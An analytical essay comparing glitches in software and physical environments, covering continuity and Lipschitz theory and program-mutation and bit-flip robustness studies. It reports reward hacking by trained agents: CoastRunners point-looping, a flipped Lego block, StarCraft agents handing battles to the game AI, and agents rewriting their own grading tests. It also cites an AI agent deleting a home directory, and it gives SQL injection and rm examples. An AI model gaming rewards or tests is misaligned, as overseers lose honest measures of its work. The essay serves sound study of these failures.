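# Why software environments reward glitch-seeking actions that physical environments rarely do

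## The assumption that similar actions have similar results

In artificial intelligence research, an environment is whatever an agent acts on and gets results from, such as a room, a game or a computer network. In everyday physical environments, a slight change in an action usually changes the result only slightly, but in software it may crash the system, break its rules or occasionally earn a far larger reward than any ordinary action. Results like these often come from glitches, which are behaviours that a system's implementation allows but its designers did not intend.

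Programs that learn by trial and error have a long record of finding glitches, mostly in games and simulators. One natural explanation is that physical environments seldom contain glitches to find. This explanation assumes that similar actions have similar results in the physical world, but not always in software.

In the eighteenth century, David Hume wrote in *Essays and treatises*, "From causes, which appear similar, we expect similar effects." He thought this summed up everything people conclude from experience, but he could not find the reasoning behind it. He also saw that similarity can mislead. Nothing is more alike than eggs, he wrote, yet nobody expects them all to taste the same. He thought people come to rely on a similarity only after long experience with things of that kind.

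### A thrown ball and a typed command

Ignoring air resistance, a ball thrown at 20 metres per second and an angle of 45 degrees travels about 40.8 metres. This distance is v²/g, the speed squared divided by the acceleration of gravity. A throw that is 1% faster goes about 41.6 metres. If the target is 45 metres away, the thrower can learn from the faster throw landing closer that increasing the speed slightly again is worth trying.

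The assumption requires only that a small enough change in the throw makes a small change in where the ball lands, a property mathematicians call continuity. The result need not grow in proportion to the action. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Deterministic Chaos* illustrates strict proportion with a ball that flies away twice as quickly when hit twice as hard, but the distance in the example above grows with the square of the speed, and the thrower is no worse off.

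Now take a typed command. The installer for Bumblebee, a graphics driver for Linux computers, once contained this line:

`rm -rf /usr /lib/nvidia-current/xorg/xorg`

The programmer meant to write the same line without the space after `/usr`. The command `rm` deletes things, the letters `-rf` make it delete a folder and everything inside without asking for confirmation, and a space separates one target from the next. The intended line removes a single subfolder, but the extra space gives the command two targets, and the first is `/usr`, the folder where Linux keeps most of its installed programs. The documentation for ShellCheck, a tool that looks for mistakes in such scripts, lists the line as a real bug. The mistake was one character in a line of about forty, and there was no intermediate version that would have warned the programmer by deleting slightly too much.

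AI agents that write their own commands also make this kind of mistake. In *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, Tom's Hardware traced the deletion to a collision between variables, the named slots where a program stores values.

Whether two actions are similar depends on how similarity is measured, and a careless choice of measure can make any environment seem to give very different results for similar actions. A sceptic could argue that the two `rm` commands were never similar, because one means "delete this subfolder" and the other means "delete the system's programs", so their different results are no surprise. But the useful measure reflects how the agent errs and explores. For a typed command that is the text, since people mistype characters and programs that search by altering commands alter characters too.

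Similar physical actions sometimes have different results. A ball thrown 1% harder may clear a fence that it would otherwise have hit. James Clerk Maxwell, in his *essay on Determinism and Free Will* (1873), called a system unstable when an infinitely small variation in its present state can make a finite difference to its future state in a finite time. His examples include a rock loosened by frost and balanced on a mountainside, and a spark that sets a forest on fire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008), Maxwell regarded such cases as violations of the "physical axiom" that like antecedents have like consequences, and thought that even two colliding spheres could violate it.

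The contrast between physics and software is therefore not absolute. In 1873, Maxwell defended ordinary prediction by arguing that these "singular points", as he called them, are isolated and make up no appreciable fraction of our lives. But he also credited all great human achievements to people taking advantage of such states when they occur, which is close to glitch-seeking.

### Agents, rewards and specifications

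Much of the evidence on this subject comes from reinforcement learning, a method in which an agent improves by trial and error. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, illustrates the method with a household robot that learns to put away a mug. The robot is the agent and the house is its environment. The reward is a number that goes up when the mug gets closer to the sink and down when the mug breaks. The policy is the rule the robot uses to choose its actions, and training adjusts the policy to make the total reward as large as possible.

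Real robots are slow and real mugs break, so researchers often train in a simulator, a program that approximates a physical or other process. Inside a simulator, the sink, the mug and gravity are all code.

A specification states what a system is meant to do, and an implementation is the code or hardware that does it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* gives the example of a phone app that blocks call centres. Its specification might require a blacklist of numbers, an update every few days, and a check of each incoming call against the list. If the finished app lets a blacklisted number through, the app is wrong and the programmer has to fix it. By contrast, when a descriptive model disagrees with the system it describes, the model needs revising.

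A simulator is software that models physics, so where it departs from real physics, the simulator is wrong. But an agent training inside it is subject only to the simulator's rules, including the wrong ones. Dharna and colleagues point out that designers leave many constraints unstated because a human player would respect them out of common sense or physical intuition, whereas only the constraints in the implementation bind an AI agent.

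### Two definitions of a glitch-seeking action

Most writing on glitch-seeking actions defines them by intent, as actions that use behaviour the designers did not mean to allow. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its subject as behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of its examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm got the reward by turning the red block upside down instead of stacking it.

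The essay *On Seeing Through and Unseeing* describes hackers as ignoring a system's surface abstractions and treating it as a source of parts, which they use to build something with different and usually unintended capabilities.

Intent is a difficult criterion to apply because it lies in the designer's head. Krakovna and colleagues compare the flipped block with Move 37, which astonished expert players and helped the Go program AlphaGo win a game in a 2016 match. Nobody had planned for either. People admire the move and complain about the flipped block because of what they wanted, and Krakovna and colleagues concede that the two kinds of solution lie on a spectrum with no objective way to tell them apart.

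Under the other definition, an action is glitch-seeking if its payoff is far higher than the payoffs of the actions most similar to it. To apply this definition, a researcher needs to measure payoff and similarity but doesn't need to know what anyone intended.

The two definitions cover overlapping but different sets of actions. A correct password is an extremely isolated peak, since it opens the account and the most similar passwords don't, but the designers meant it to work that way. Flipping the Lego block went against the designers' wishes, but tipping it over a little faster, or a little to the left, would presumably earn much the same reward.

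The choice of definition determines whether there is anything to investigate. Philosophers of technology distinguish artifacts, which people make to serve a function, from natural objects such as rocks and cats. A rock has no specification to depart from, so under the intent definition nature cannot contain glitches. The claim that software has glitches and physics does not is then true by definition, and no experiment could support or refute it.

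Krakovna and colleagues come near this position when they remark that the real world has no simulator bugs, but they argue that the underlying problem is a failure of abstraction, in which the designer assumed something false about the environment. Designers can make false assumptions about any environment. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a system for managing real traffic whose designers assumed that the routing infrastructure had no security holes. Physical artifacts also have designers, so a door lock or a robot arm can have glitches even though the steel in it cannot. Taken strictly, the intent definition therefore separates designed things from undesigned things, rather than software from physics.

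The payoff definition is better for testing the contrast between software and physical environments because it makes the contrast an empirical claim that could be false. Researchers can alter actions slightly in a program and in a physical rig and record what happens. They might find that most small changes have little effect in most programs, or that a patient search of physical devices also turns up isolated peaks in payoff. They would still need to consider intent to distinguish a stolen login from an ordinary one.

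### Flaws in the reward and flaws in the environment

Dharna and colleagues divide reward hacking, the usual name for earning reward in an unintended way, into two overlapping categories. In the first, the reward is flawed, so the agent follows the rules but earns reward for something its designers did not want. In the second, the reward may be reasonable, but a glitch or omission in the environment lets the agent bypass the challenge.

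The standard example of a flawed reward comes from a boat-racing game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers used that score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the aim of finishing the race.

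The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players, even though it caught fire repeatedly, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track.

CoastRunners was working as designed when the targets reappeared. The circling probably wasn't an isolated payoff peak, either. A boat that turned a little wide might miss one target and still hit the other two, so the agent could have improved its score gradually, lap by lap. This is a guess, because OpenAI did not report how quickly the score dropped as the boat strayed from the best loop, but the ordinary trial-and-error training that found the loop works best when such gradual improvement is possible.

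Other writers make a similar distinction in different terms. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reserves the term reward hacking for loopholes in the reward and lists simulator bugs as a separate kind of failure. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which deliberately plants exploitable flaws in test environments, uses "logical bug" for a flaw in the environment's source code. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) sorts cases into four levels by where the exploit takes place. The environment level includes cases such as an agent rewriting the tests that grade it.

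The boundary between environment cases and reward cases is fuzzy, as Dharna and colleagues acknowledge. Even the behaviour in CoastRunners depended on the environment, since the agent would probably not have gone round in circles if the targets had been laid out differently or there had been no lagoon. In another of their cases, agents learning to fight battles in StarCraft II left the area in which they had control, and the game's built-in AI took over and fought for them. The researchers changed the code at the edge of that area, so Dharna and colleagues classify the case under the environment. If the researchers had penalised the agents for leaving instead, the same behaviour would have been classified under the reward.

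Classifying a trick by how it is repaired is odd. A more consistent test would be whether the trick still works once the environment behaves as its builders believed it did. The CoastRunners loop would still work, because the game already behaved that way, but the StarCraft trick would not.

An agent can exploit a flawed reward without a glitch. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a drone that is rewarded for covering users with a signal and hovers near them while its battery drains to a dangerous level. This can happen even when air, gravity and batteries all behave smoothly. A long list of reward hacks is therefore weak evidence that software environments differ from physical ones, unless the list excludes cases that a smooth environment would also have allowed.

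### What the evidence has to settle

Maxwell's claim that singular points are rare was an impression, and so is the opposite claim about software, that one wrong character ruins everything. Testing either claim requires counting how often a small change to an action, or to the program that receives it, has a large effect.

For glitch-seeking to work, some of the large effects must also raise the agent's reward. The stray space in the Bumblebee installer had an enormous effect but helped nobody. An environment can have many places where a small change in action sharply lowers the reward and very few where it sharply raises it.

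Then a search has to find the peak and get back to it. Gradual improvement, which works well for the ball-thrower, is of little use for finding an isolated peak, because the results of neighbouring actions don't indicate that it is there. Eight lower-case letters can form about 209 billion passwords. A program that could test a million a second would try them all in about 58 hours, while a person turning a dial would not finish in a lifetime. Software may also make repetition easier. A deterministic program gives exactly the same result whenever the same actions start from the same state, and an operator can often restore that state at will, whereas Maxwell's rock can't be returned to exactly the state it was in before it rolled down the mountain.

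## Theory of continuity in physics and in programs

### Continuity and Lipschitz continuity

Continuity, the property that lets the ball-thrower improve by small steps, has an exact definition. Write f(x) for the result of an action x. The function f is continuous at x if, for every tolerance ε > 0, there is some distance δ > 0 such that

|f(x′) − f(x)| < ε whenever |x′ − x| < δ

So if the thrower wants the ball to land within 10 centimetres of the same spot, some limit on the change in speed will guarantee it. But the definition would still hold if that limit were a billionth of a metre per second.

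Lipschitz continuity is stronger because it sets a maximum rate of change. A function is K-Lipschitz if, for every pair of inputs,

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ K × |x′ − x|

For a ball thrown at 45 degrees and at most 30 metres per second, K is about 6.1, so an error of 0.1 metres per second in the speed moves the landing point by at most 61 centimetres. Without an upper limit on speed, the function is still continuous, but no value of K is large enough, because the distance grows with the square of the speed.

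A continuous payoff can still have an isolated peak, since it can be zero everywhere except for a spike a trillionth of a unit wide. A Lipschitz constant limits how narrow such a peak can be. If the payoff is K-Lipschitz and some action pays H, then every action within H/(2K) of it pays at least H/2. With H = 1 and K = 2, every action within a quarter of a unit pays at least 1/2, so a search that tries evenly spaced actions half a unit apart will find one of them.

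### What a tester gains from a Lipschitz constant

Suppose the outcome of running a machine is a 2-Lipschitz function of a setting between 0 and 1, and an engineer tests the settings 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. Every untested setting is within 0.05 of a tested one, so its outcome differs from the nearest test result by at most 2 × 0.05 = 0.1. If all eleven results are below 4.8 and the machine breaks only if the outcome reaches 5, the engineer knows that no setting in the interval will break it.

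The number of tests grows quickly with the number of inputs. With ten independent inputs and the same spacing, the engineer needs 11¹⁰ tests, or about 26 billion. A Lipschitz constant makes a finite number of tests sufficient, but that may still be too many to run.

Suppose a program takes a 64-bit number, which is written with 64 zeros and ones, and returns 1 for one special value and 0 for every other input. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, so a trillion random tests have about a 5 in 100 million chance of finding the special value. At a million tests a second, those tests would take about twelve days, and testing every input would take more than 580,000 years.

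How isolated this peak is depends on what the searcher can observe. A searcher who can read the program's code will find the special value there. If the program compared the number with the special value one byte (eight bits) at a time, and its running time showed how many bytes were right so far, the searcher could find each byte separately. This would take at most 256 tries for each of the eight bytes, or 2,048 in all.

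### Parnas and Dijkstra on discontinuous software

In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, David Parnas (1985) used the lack of continuity to explain why software is less reliable than other engineering products. He had just resigned from a panel on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. He believed nobody could ever trust the software the shield needed.

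Parnas argued that traditional engineering rests on analog systems, which continuous functions describe well within a broad operating range, and that such systems therefore contain "no hidden surprises". Engineers keep every component within its normal range, analyse the system mathematically, and test that the components stay in range. Circuits with a few switching components, such as diodes, have a small number of operating states, and engineers can apply the same mathematics within each state.

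Digital systems need a different approach. Before computers, digital systems had so few states that engineers could test them all. Computer hardware has far more states, but it consists largely of copies of small circuits that engineers can test exhaustively. Software has even more states, hardly any repetition, and no continuity. Parnas called this a fundamental difference that better technology would not remove. He thought mathematical logic might take the place of calculus, but in 1985 the formulas describing a program were often harder to understand than the program.

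Parnas wrote that in a continuous system, small changes in inputs always cause correspondingly small changes in outputs. Strictly, this is the Lipschitz property with a modest K, where the output changes by at most K times the change in input. A function can be continuous and still have a very narrow spike. His argument still holds because the engineer's "normal operating range" is, in effect, the region where K is known and modest. Outside that range, physical systems can behave unexpectedly too.

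In *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* (1988), Edsger Dijkstra, one of the founders of the study of programming, pointed out that most familiar devices are continuous over a large range. Pressing a pencil slightly harder gives a slightly thicker line, and a violinist who slightly misplaces a finger plays slightly out of tune. Someone who has tried a hammer on the smallest and largest nails in a range will trust it with the sizes in between. In a program, by contrast, changing a single bit can have drastic consequences. Dijkstra concluded that computing has "no meaningful metric" in which small changes and small effects go together, and never will.

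A metric is a rule for measuring the distance between two things. Dijkstra's examples show that one obvious metric, the number of changed bits, is a poor guide to effects. In a 32-bit whole number, flipping the lowest bit changes the value by 1, while flipping the highest changes it by 2,147,483,648. But the failure of one metric does not establish his conclusion that every metric fails. In this example, the ordinary difference between the values before and after the flip works well.

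Defining the distance between two programs as the largest difference in their behaviour also guarantees that small changes have small effects, but only trivially. A tester would have to know a change's effects before calculating whether it is small. This is presumably why Dijkstra included the word "meaningful".

*Metric Reasoning About λ-Terms* (Crubillé and Dal Lago, 2017) studies a distance of this kind for small programming languages that include coin flips. The distance between two programs is found by inserting each into the same larger program and comparing the chances that the larger program finishes. It is the greatest difference in those chances that any larger program can produce.

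Suppose one program always finishes and another fails to finish once in a thousand runs. A larger program that runs the first one 10,000 times in a row is certain to finish, but if it runs the second one instead, its chance of finishing is about 0.005%. More repetitions bring that chance arbitrarily close to zero, so the distance between the two programs is 1, the maximum, even though they would rarely differ in a single run.

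Copying does not always amplify a difference this much. In the most natural of these languages, a program that never finishes and one that finishes half the time are only 1/2 apart, however often the larger program copies them. If the language also lets programs run copies side by side and continue as soon as one finishes, every difference becomes maximal. Dijkstra's pessimism is therefore justified for some languages but exaggerated for others.

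Denning (1989) printed Dijkstra's talk in *Teaching Computing Science* with replies from seven computer scientists. One of them, Parnas, objected that sensitivity to minor changes was not confined to digital technology. Resonance can make a structure extremely sensitive to the frequency of a vibration and cause an unexpected collapse. Richard Hamming thought ordinary language was just as vulnerable to a single error.

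William Scherlis accepted that software is discontinuous in principle, but said that designers of large systems deliberately aim for a "coarse continuity", in which a small investment yields a small improvement. This makes software easier to extend, but it gives little protection against a wrong character in a command. Dijkstra's closing reply did not address sensitivity to small changes.

### Continuity proofs for programs

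*Continuity and Robustness of Programs* (Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman, 2012) posed a more direct challenge by proving that many everyday programs are continuous or even Lipschitz. The paper measures the change to a list of numbers by the largest change to any item. By this measure, sorting is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that the output never changes by more than the input. Suppose the list (5.0, 5.4) becomes (5.5, 4.9), a change of 0.5 in each item. The program now has to swap the items, which it did not do before, but the sorted list changes only from (5.0, 5.4) to (4.9, 5.5), or by 0.1 in each item.

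The travel time of the fastest route through a road network is also Lipschitz in the travel times of its roads. If there are N stretches of road and each takes up to a minute longer, the fastest journey takes at most N minutes longer. The best route can still change abruptly. If two routes take 10.0 and 10.1 minutes, a delay of 0.2 minutes on the first makes the second faster, but adds only 0.1 minutes to the fastest journey. An agent rewarded for short journeys would therefore have to switch routes suddenly, while the best reward it could get would change only gradually.

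The knapsack problem asks for the most valuable set of items whose total cost fits a budget. A small change in the budget can make the payoff itself jump. If the only item costs 10 and is worth 1,000, a budget of 10 yields 1,000 and a budget of 9.99 yields nothing. Chaudhuri and colleagues conclude that the best total value is discontinuous in the costs and the budget, but Lipschitz in the values of the items.

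This jump is a cliff rather than an isolated peak, because every budget of 10 or more buys the item. If both sides of a cliff are wide, a random search will soon find them. Discontinuity is neither necessary nor sufficient for an isolated peak, since the spike a trillionth of a unit wide was continuous and the knapsack cliff has no peak.

The usual source of discontinuity in a program is a branch, an instruction to do one thing if a condition holds and another if it does not. The slightest change to an input can flip the condition. Chaudhuri and colleagues showed that a branch keeps the program continuous if each side is continuous and the two sides agree at the boundary. One of their examples halves x if x is greater than 2, and otherwise replaces it with −5x + 11. At x = 2 both formulas give 1, so the output doesn't jump, and the steeper slope makes the program 5-Lipschitz. If the constant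 were 12 instead of 11, the formulas would give 1 and 2 at the boundary, and the output would jump.

Loops, which repeat an instruction until some condition is met, need more care because a tiny change to the input may cause an extra repetition. The basic proof method requires each repetition to be continuous and any extra repetition to have no effect. It fails for Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm because a tiny change can reorder steps that were tied. Chaudhuri and colleagues solved this by treating tied steps as a group, since the group's overall result is the same in any order.

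They built a mostly automatic checker from these rules and tested it on 13 continuous algorithms. The checker proved 11 continuous, including Dijkstra's algorithm, and found the best possible Lipschitz constant for 9. So at least one of Dijkstra's programs has a suitable metric in which small changes have small effects.

These proofs cover textbook algorithms working on idealised numbers with unlimited decimal places. When the inputs are whole numbers, every program is continuous, even the 64-bit program with one special value, because the nearest different input is a full unit away and the only "arbitrarily small" change is no change at all. A tester therefore learns nothing from continuity. The program's Lipschitz constant, K, is more informative. If the inputs are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, K is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, compared with 2 in the engineer's example. It may therefore be more useful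 to compare software with physical systems by how large K is over the range that an agent can explore, rather than by whether they are continuous.

The proofs also depend on the choice of metric. Chaudhuri and colleagues treat lists of different lengths as infinitely far apart. If a command is a list of characters, the stray space in the Bumblebee installer was an infinitely large change, so no Lipschitz constant limits its effect. Chaudhuri and colleagues concede that complete software systems are rarely continuous, but hope to identify continuous modules within them.

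Those modules would be easier to test because, as Chaudhuri and colleagues note, a robust program has no isolated "peaks" where the output differs greatly from the outputs for nearby inputs, so random tests are more likely to cover everything it does. *Technical Perspective*, a commentary published with their paper, suggests that testing works in practice because programmers naturally aim for continuity, even though nothing forces a program to obey mathematical or physical laws. This is plausible for the inputs that programmers have in mind, but less reassuring when an agent searches for inputs they never considered.

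### Comparing properties instead of raw inputs

If counting changed characters is a poor measure of similarity, a better one might compare the properties that matter. Campion, Mastroeni and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Lipschitz Continuity*, developed a general version of this idea. Let η(x) be the chosen property of an input and ρ(f(x)) the chosen property of the output. A program f has the new kind of continuity if, for some constant k and all inputs x and y,

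distance between ρ(f(x)) and ρ(f(y)) ≤ k × distance between η(x) and η(y)

One of their examples is a simple malware detector that counts how often a suspicious pattern appears in a file and reports only the range the count falls in, such as 0–9 or 10–19. The relevant property of the file is which bytes it contains, regardless of order. Rearranging the bytes should then leave the verdict unchanged, and altering a few of them should move it only slightly. The file's length would be a useless property, because "aaaa" and "bbbb" are equally long, but the first contains four "a"s and the second contains none.

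An earlier draft by Campion and colleagues includes a program that is Lipschitz only in the new sense. It takes a set of strings and joins every pair. If the metric counts how many different lengths a set contains, ten different lengths can become 55, and no fixed k covers every case. If the property is instead the set of all beginnings of the strings, only the longest string matters, and its length doubles, so the program satisfies the condition with k = 2.

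The same approach also describes some attacks. Suppose a website looks up a user by number and pastes whatever the visitor types into a database query. If the visitor types `3 OR 1 = 1`, the database selects the whole table, because `1 = 1` is true for every row. This attack is called SQL injection. Campion and colleagues propose comparing inputs by how many logical operators, such as `OR`, they contain. A legitimate user number contains none and selects at most one row. The attack contains one operator, and in a table of a million users it selects a million rows. The site would satisfy the condition only with a k of about a million, which is too large to offer any protection.

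This partly answers Dijkstra, because it gives designers a way to build meaningful metrics. But they must choose the right property for each program, and the guarantee does not automatically extend to larger systems. With ordinary Lipschitz continuity, if one program's output becomes another's input, the Lipschitz constant of the combined program is at most the product of the two programs' constants. Campion and colleagues found that this bound does not always hold for their version, because the property that describes one program's output may not be the one that matters for the next program's input. They list extra conditions that restore the guarantee.

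### Chaos, fracture, contact and phase changes

Chaotic physical systems also depart from the smooth behaviour of the thrown ball. They remain continuous, but small differences grow exponentially, so K becomes enormous. For example, if the angle of a point on a circle doubles at every step, two points that start a trillionth of a turn apart are about half a turn apart after 39 steps. Any fixed number of steps is continuous, but the Lipschitz constant after n steps is 2ⁿ.

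Chaos does not usually produce rare, high peaks in payoff. How a coin lands depends very sensitively on how it is tossed, but about half of all vigorous tosses come up heads, and so do about half of the tosses similar to any particular one. The payoff from a bet on heads therefore has many narrow peaks, all equally high. A gambler can easily hit one of them but would find it very hard to hit the same one again.

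In fracture and contact, a small change in input can cause an abrupt change in outcome. A glass rod bends slightly further under each extra gram until one more gram snaps it. A billiard ball either hits another ball or misses it by a millimetre. At a fine enough scale even these events are gradual, since cracks take time to spread and colliding balls deform as they touch, but this rarely helps someone who can control only the load or the aim.

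Whether a phase change is continuous can depend on the variable it is plotted against. Water expands by about 9% when it freezes at 0 °C, so its volume jumps as a function of temperature. But the volume changes gradually as a function of the heat removed, because a kilogram of water has to lose about 334 kilojoules to freeze completely.

### Turing's opposite contrast

Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) describes the physical universe as sensitive to tiny changes and the computer as predictable. Moving a single electron by a billionth of a centimetre, Turing wrote, might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. Discrete-state machines, which jump from one definite state to another, do not have this sensitivity. His example is a wheel that clicks through a third of a turn every second and so has three positions. If it stops a fraction of a degree off, it is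 still in the same position.

Turing admitted that discrete-state machines are a fiction, because "everything really moves continuously". But he thought that even with real computers, reasonably accurate knowledge of the machine's state at one moment gives reasonably accurate knowledge of it any number of steps later.

This only appears to contradict Dijkstra, because the two were considering different kinds of small change. Suppose each component in a circuit treats any voltage below 0.4 volts as a 0 and any voltage above 0.6 volts as a 1, then outputs exactly 0 volts or 1 volt. If a stray 0.1 volts is added to a 0, the next component removes it. But a stray 0.7 volts turns the 0 into a 1, and later components preserve the wrong bit as reliably as the right one.

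The small changes Turing discusses are physical disturbances too weak to flip a bit, which the machine erases, while Dijkstra's small change is a flipped bit, which the machine keeps and acts on. Turing calculated that the Manchester computer of his day had about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states. An error of a few percent in measuring its voltages would not harm a prediction of what it would do, but a single wrong bit in the record of its state could make the prediction worthless.

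The stability that Turing described also helps with glitch-seeking. The machine erases weak disturbances, so it can repeat a long sequence of operations exactly. An agent can therefore return to an isolated peak far more reliably than the gambler can repeat a coin toss.

### What a sensitive physical system can pay

Noise makes narrow reward peaks less valuable in physical environments. Suppose a peak of width w gives a reward of H, the area around it gives none, and a hand aiming at the peak lands at random within a range of width s. If s is larger than w, the average reward is H × w/s. For a peak a micrometre wide and a hand accurate to a millimetre, the average reward is a thousandth of H.

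This kind of noise also makes the average payoff Lipschitz. If every payoff lies between 0 and H, changing the aim by a distance d changes the average by at most H × d/s, however jagged the underlying payoffs are. A typed command has no such noise, since the computer receives exactly the characters the agent sends.

Friction often has a smoothing effect too. Marbles released at different points in a bowl all come to rest at the bottom, so the differences between their starting points shrink. Friction also limits resonance, which was Parnas's example of sensitivity in older technologies. A structure pushed in time with its natural frequency swings much further than it would under a steady push of the same strength. The ratio between the two swings, called Q, rises as friction falls. With a Q of 1,000 and a natural frequency of 1,000 vibrations per second, pushing half a vibration per second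 too fast or too slow reduces the swing to about 71% of its maximum. With a tenth of the friction, the resonance peak would be ten times as high and a tenth as wide.

Friction can create cliffs too. A heavy crate may not move at all until the push exceeds some threshold, when it suddenly slides.

Conservation laws set a more basic limit, because quantities such as energy and momentum can move around but cannot appear from nothing. Suppose a skier's weight sets off an avalanche of 10,000 tonnes that falls 500 metres. The snow releases about 49 billion joules, hundreds of millions of times more energy than the skier's last step supplied. But all of that energy was already stored in the snow because of its height, and the slope cannot release as much again until more snow builds up. Conservation of energy limits the total effect to the energy stored beforehand, but it does not limit how large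 the effect can be relative to the trigger.

A program can create a value by writing it. A score of 2,147,483,647 fits into the same 32 bits as a score of 1 and takes about as much electricity to store. Programmers often add conservation laws, such as a rule in banking software that every payment into one account must come out of another. Such a rule holds only if every piece of code that can change a balance enforces it. Even the energy in a physics simulator is a number that faulty arithmetic can increase.

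Conservation laws limit only the quantities they cover, which do not include money, information or access. A stolen key supplies almost no energy, but it may open a vault. How the reward is measured therefore matters even for a physical machine. A robot arm rewarded for the true height of a block can lift it only as far as its reach and motors allow. If the reward is a camera's estimate of the height, anything that makes the camera overestimate the height raises the reward, and no conservation law limits the size of that error.

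## Experiments that make small random changes to programs

Dijkstra claimed that changing a single bit can have drastic consequences. Researchers have measured how often this happens by making thousands or millions of small random changes to programs and checking which ones still work.

### Random edits to the code

In *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012), Schulte, Fry and colleagues made random edits to 22 programs, ranging from sorting routines of about 30 lines to an audio encoder of about 59,000. Each edit deleted a statement, copied one to another place, or swapped two. They also made the same kinds of edit to assembly code, the list of elementary processor instructions that a compiler produces from the source.

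Mutational robustness is the share of edited programs that still compile and pass every test. Schulte and colleagues made at least 200 variants of each program with each kind of edit. On average 36.8% of the variants passed, and no program scored below 21.2%. Some harmless edits are easy to understand, such as swapping the two sorting steps in quicksort, which splits a list in two and sorts each part. The result is the same whichever part is sorted first.

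An edited program may also pass because the tests are poor. Schulte and colleagues edited only code that the tests ran, since an edit anywhere else would have passed automatically. But a test can run a line without checking what it does. When bubble sort, a simple sorting program, only had to compile and run without crashing, its robustness was 84.8%. With tests that checked its output, its robustness was about 26%.

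The sorting programs, whose tests covered every instruction, had an average robustness of 26.7%. The average was 29.8% for a set of benchmark programs that each had thousands of tests, and 43.7% for ordinary working software, whose tests were much less complete. Weak tests may account for much of the gap between the last two groups, although the programs also differ in other ways.

Weak tests probably don't account for all the robustness. Schulte and colleagues examined 35 edited versions of bubble sort that had passed their tests, and all still sorted correctly. Twelve differed only in the spaces or line breaks they printed. This is good evidence for bubble sort but hard to extend to a program of 59,000 lines. *A Journey Among Java Neutral Program Variants* (2019) also concluded that mutational robustness is an inherent property of software.

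*Software Entropy* (2026) takes a less favourable view, treating a large region of passing variants as a sign that the tests are too permissive. For *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had AI agents write new versions of ten Linux utilities. The new version of `less`, a text viewer, accepted eleven options and then ignored them, yet passed 1,217 of its 1,221 tests. With tests this permissive, an edit that disabled one of those options in a working copy could count as harmless.

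Even taken at face value, the average means about 63% of the edits made a program fail to compile or fail a test. But deleting a whole statement is a much larger change than flipping a bit, and a program can fail a test without failing drastically.

### Altered values during a run

In *Correctness Attraction*, Danglot, Preux and colleagues (2016) altered one value while a program ran, without editing its code. In each run, they either added 1 to one whole number or flipped one true/false value. For a fixed set of inputs, they tried every place and moment at which such a change was possible.

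Danglot and colleagues altered runs of ten Java programs, each between 42 and 568 lines long. Each program had a test that fully determined whether its output was correct. For instance, a compression program passed only if decompressing its output gave back the original text. Of 2,917,701 altered runs, 67.8% still produced a correct output. The researchers call this correctness attraction, by analogy with a ball that rolls back to the bottom of a basin after a push.

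| Program | Correct after adding 1 to a number | Correct after flipping a true/false value |
|---|---|---|
| Canny (finds edges in images) | 94% | 72% |
| Laguerre (solves polynomial equations) | 90% | 84% |
| Quicksort | 77% | 47% |
| Linear regression | 47% | 0.04% |
| MD5 (computes a short fingerprint of a text) | 29% | 1% |
| Average of all ten programs | 66% | 37% |

The differences come from how the programs work. Quicksort picks one item and compares the others with it, and it sorts correctly whichever item it picks. The edge detector averages the brightness of neighbouring pixels, so an error of 1 in a single pixel disappears. MD5's designers wanted every bit of the text to affect the fingerprint, so even a small error changes the result.

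Averages also hide differences within a program. Quicksort has 41 places where the researchers could add 1 to a number. At 19 of them the change never made the output incorrect, and at three it always did.

Failures are far rarer in a small loop that Danglot and colleagues use as an illustration. It counts down from a starting number, drops the last two binary digits of each value, and records every position in which a 1 remains. Adding 1 to a value during a run gave a wrong answer in only five of 4,950 runs. Those five runs started from 3, 7, 15, 31 or 63, and the addition came at the first step. Each of these numbers is one below a power of two, so adding 1 produces a 1 in a binary position where the loop would otherwise never have had one. A hundred runs chosen at random would miss all five failures about 90% of the time, but someone who had read the code could predict them.

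Danglot and colleagues acknowledge that their percentages may be too high, because even a perfect test applies only to the inputs they chose. In MD5, stopping one loop early often seemed harmless with texts of 100 characters, but with a text of 10,000 characters it produced the wrong hash.

### Flipped bits in hardware

Engineers study flipped bits because stray particles can flip bits in real computers. *FastFlip* (2024) lists five possible outcomes. The flip may have no effect on the output, crash the program, make it run too long, cause an error that the system can detect, or change the output without warning, which engineers call silent data corruption.

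How often each outcome occurs depends heavily on which bit flips. *PRESAGE* (2016) flipped bits in the calculations that determine where in memory a program reads or writes. In 100,000 runs of unprotected programs, the share of flips that silently corrupted the output ranged from 2.3% to 43.6%, depending on the program and the type of fault. This target was deliberately sensitive, so the figures are a poor guide to flips in general. *CHAOS* (2026), a tool for injecting hardware faults into a simulated computer, usually crashed the program when it flipped several bits in the processor's registers or its fastest caches. Faults elsewhere rarely caused crashes, and most either had no effect or silently corrupted the output.

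The number of flipped bits can matter less than their location. *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model* (2020) describes injecting over 115,000 errors into programs for graphics processors. Flipping two bits in the register that held an instruction's result had about the same effects as flipping one.

*FlipTracker* (2018) looked for the sources of resilience in ten scientific computing programs. Two of the patterns it identified are overwriting and repeated addition. A wrong value does no harm if the program replaces it before using it. If a running total is off by 1 and the program then adds a million correct units, the final error is about one part in a million.

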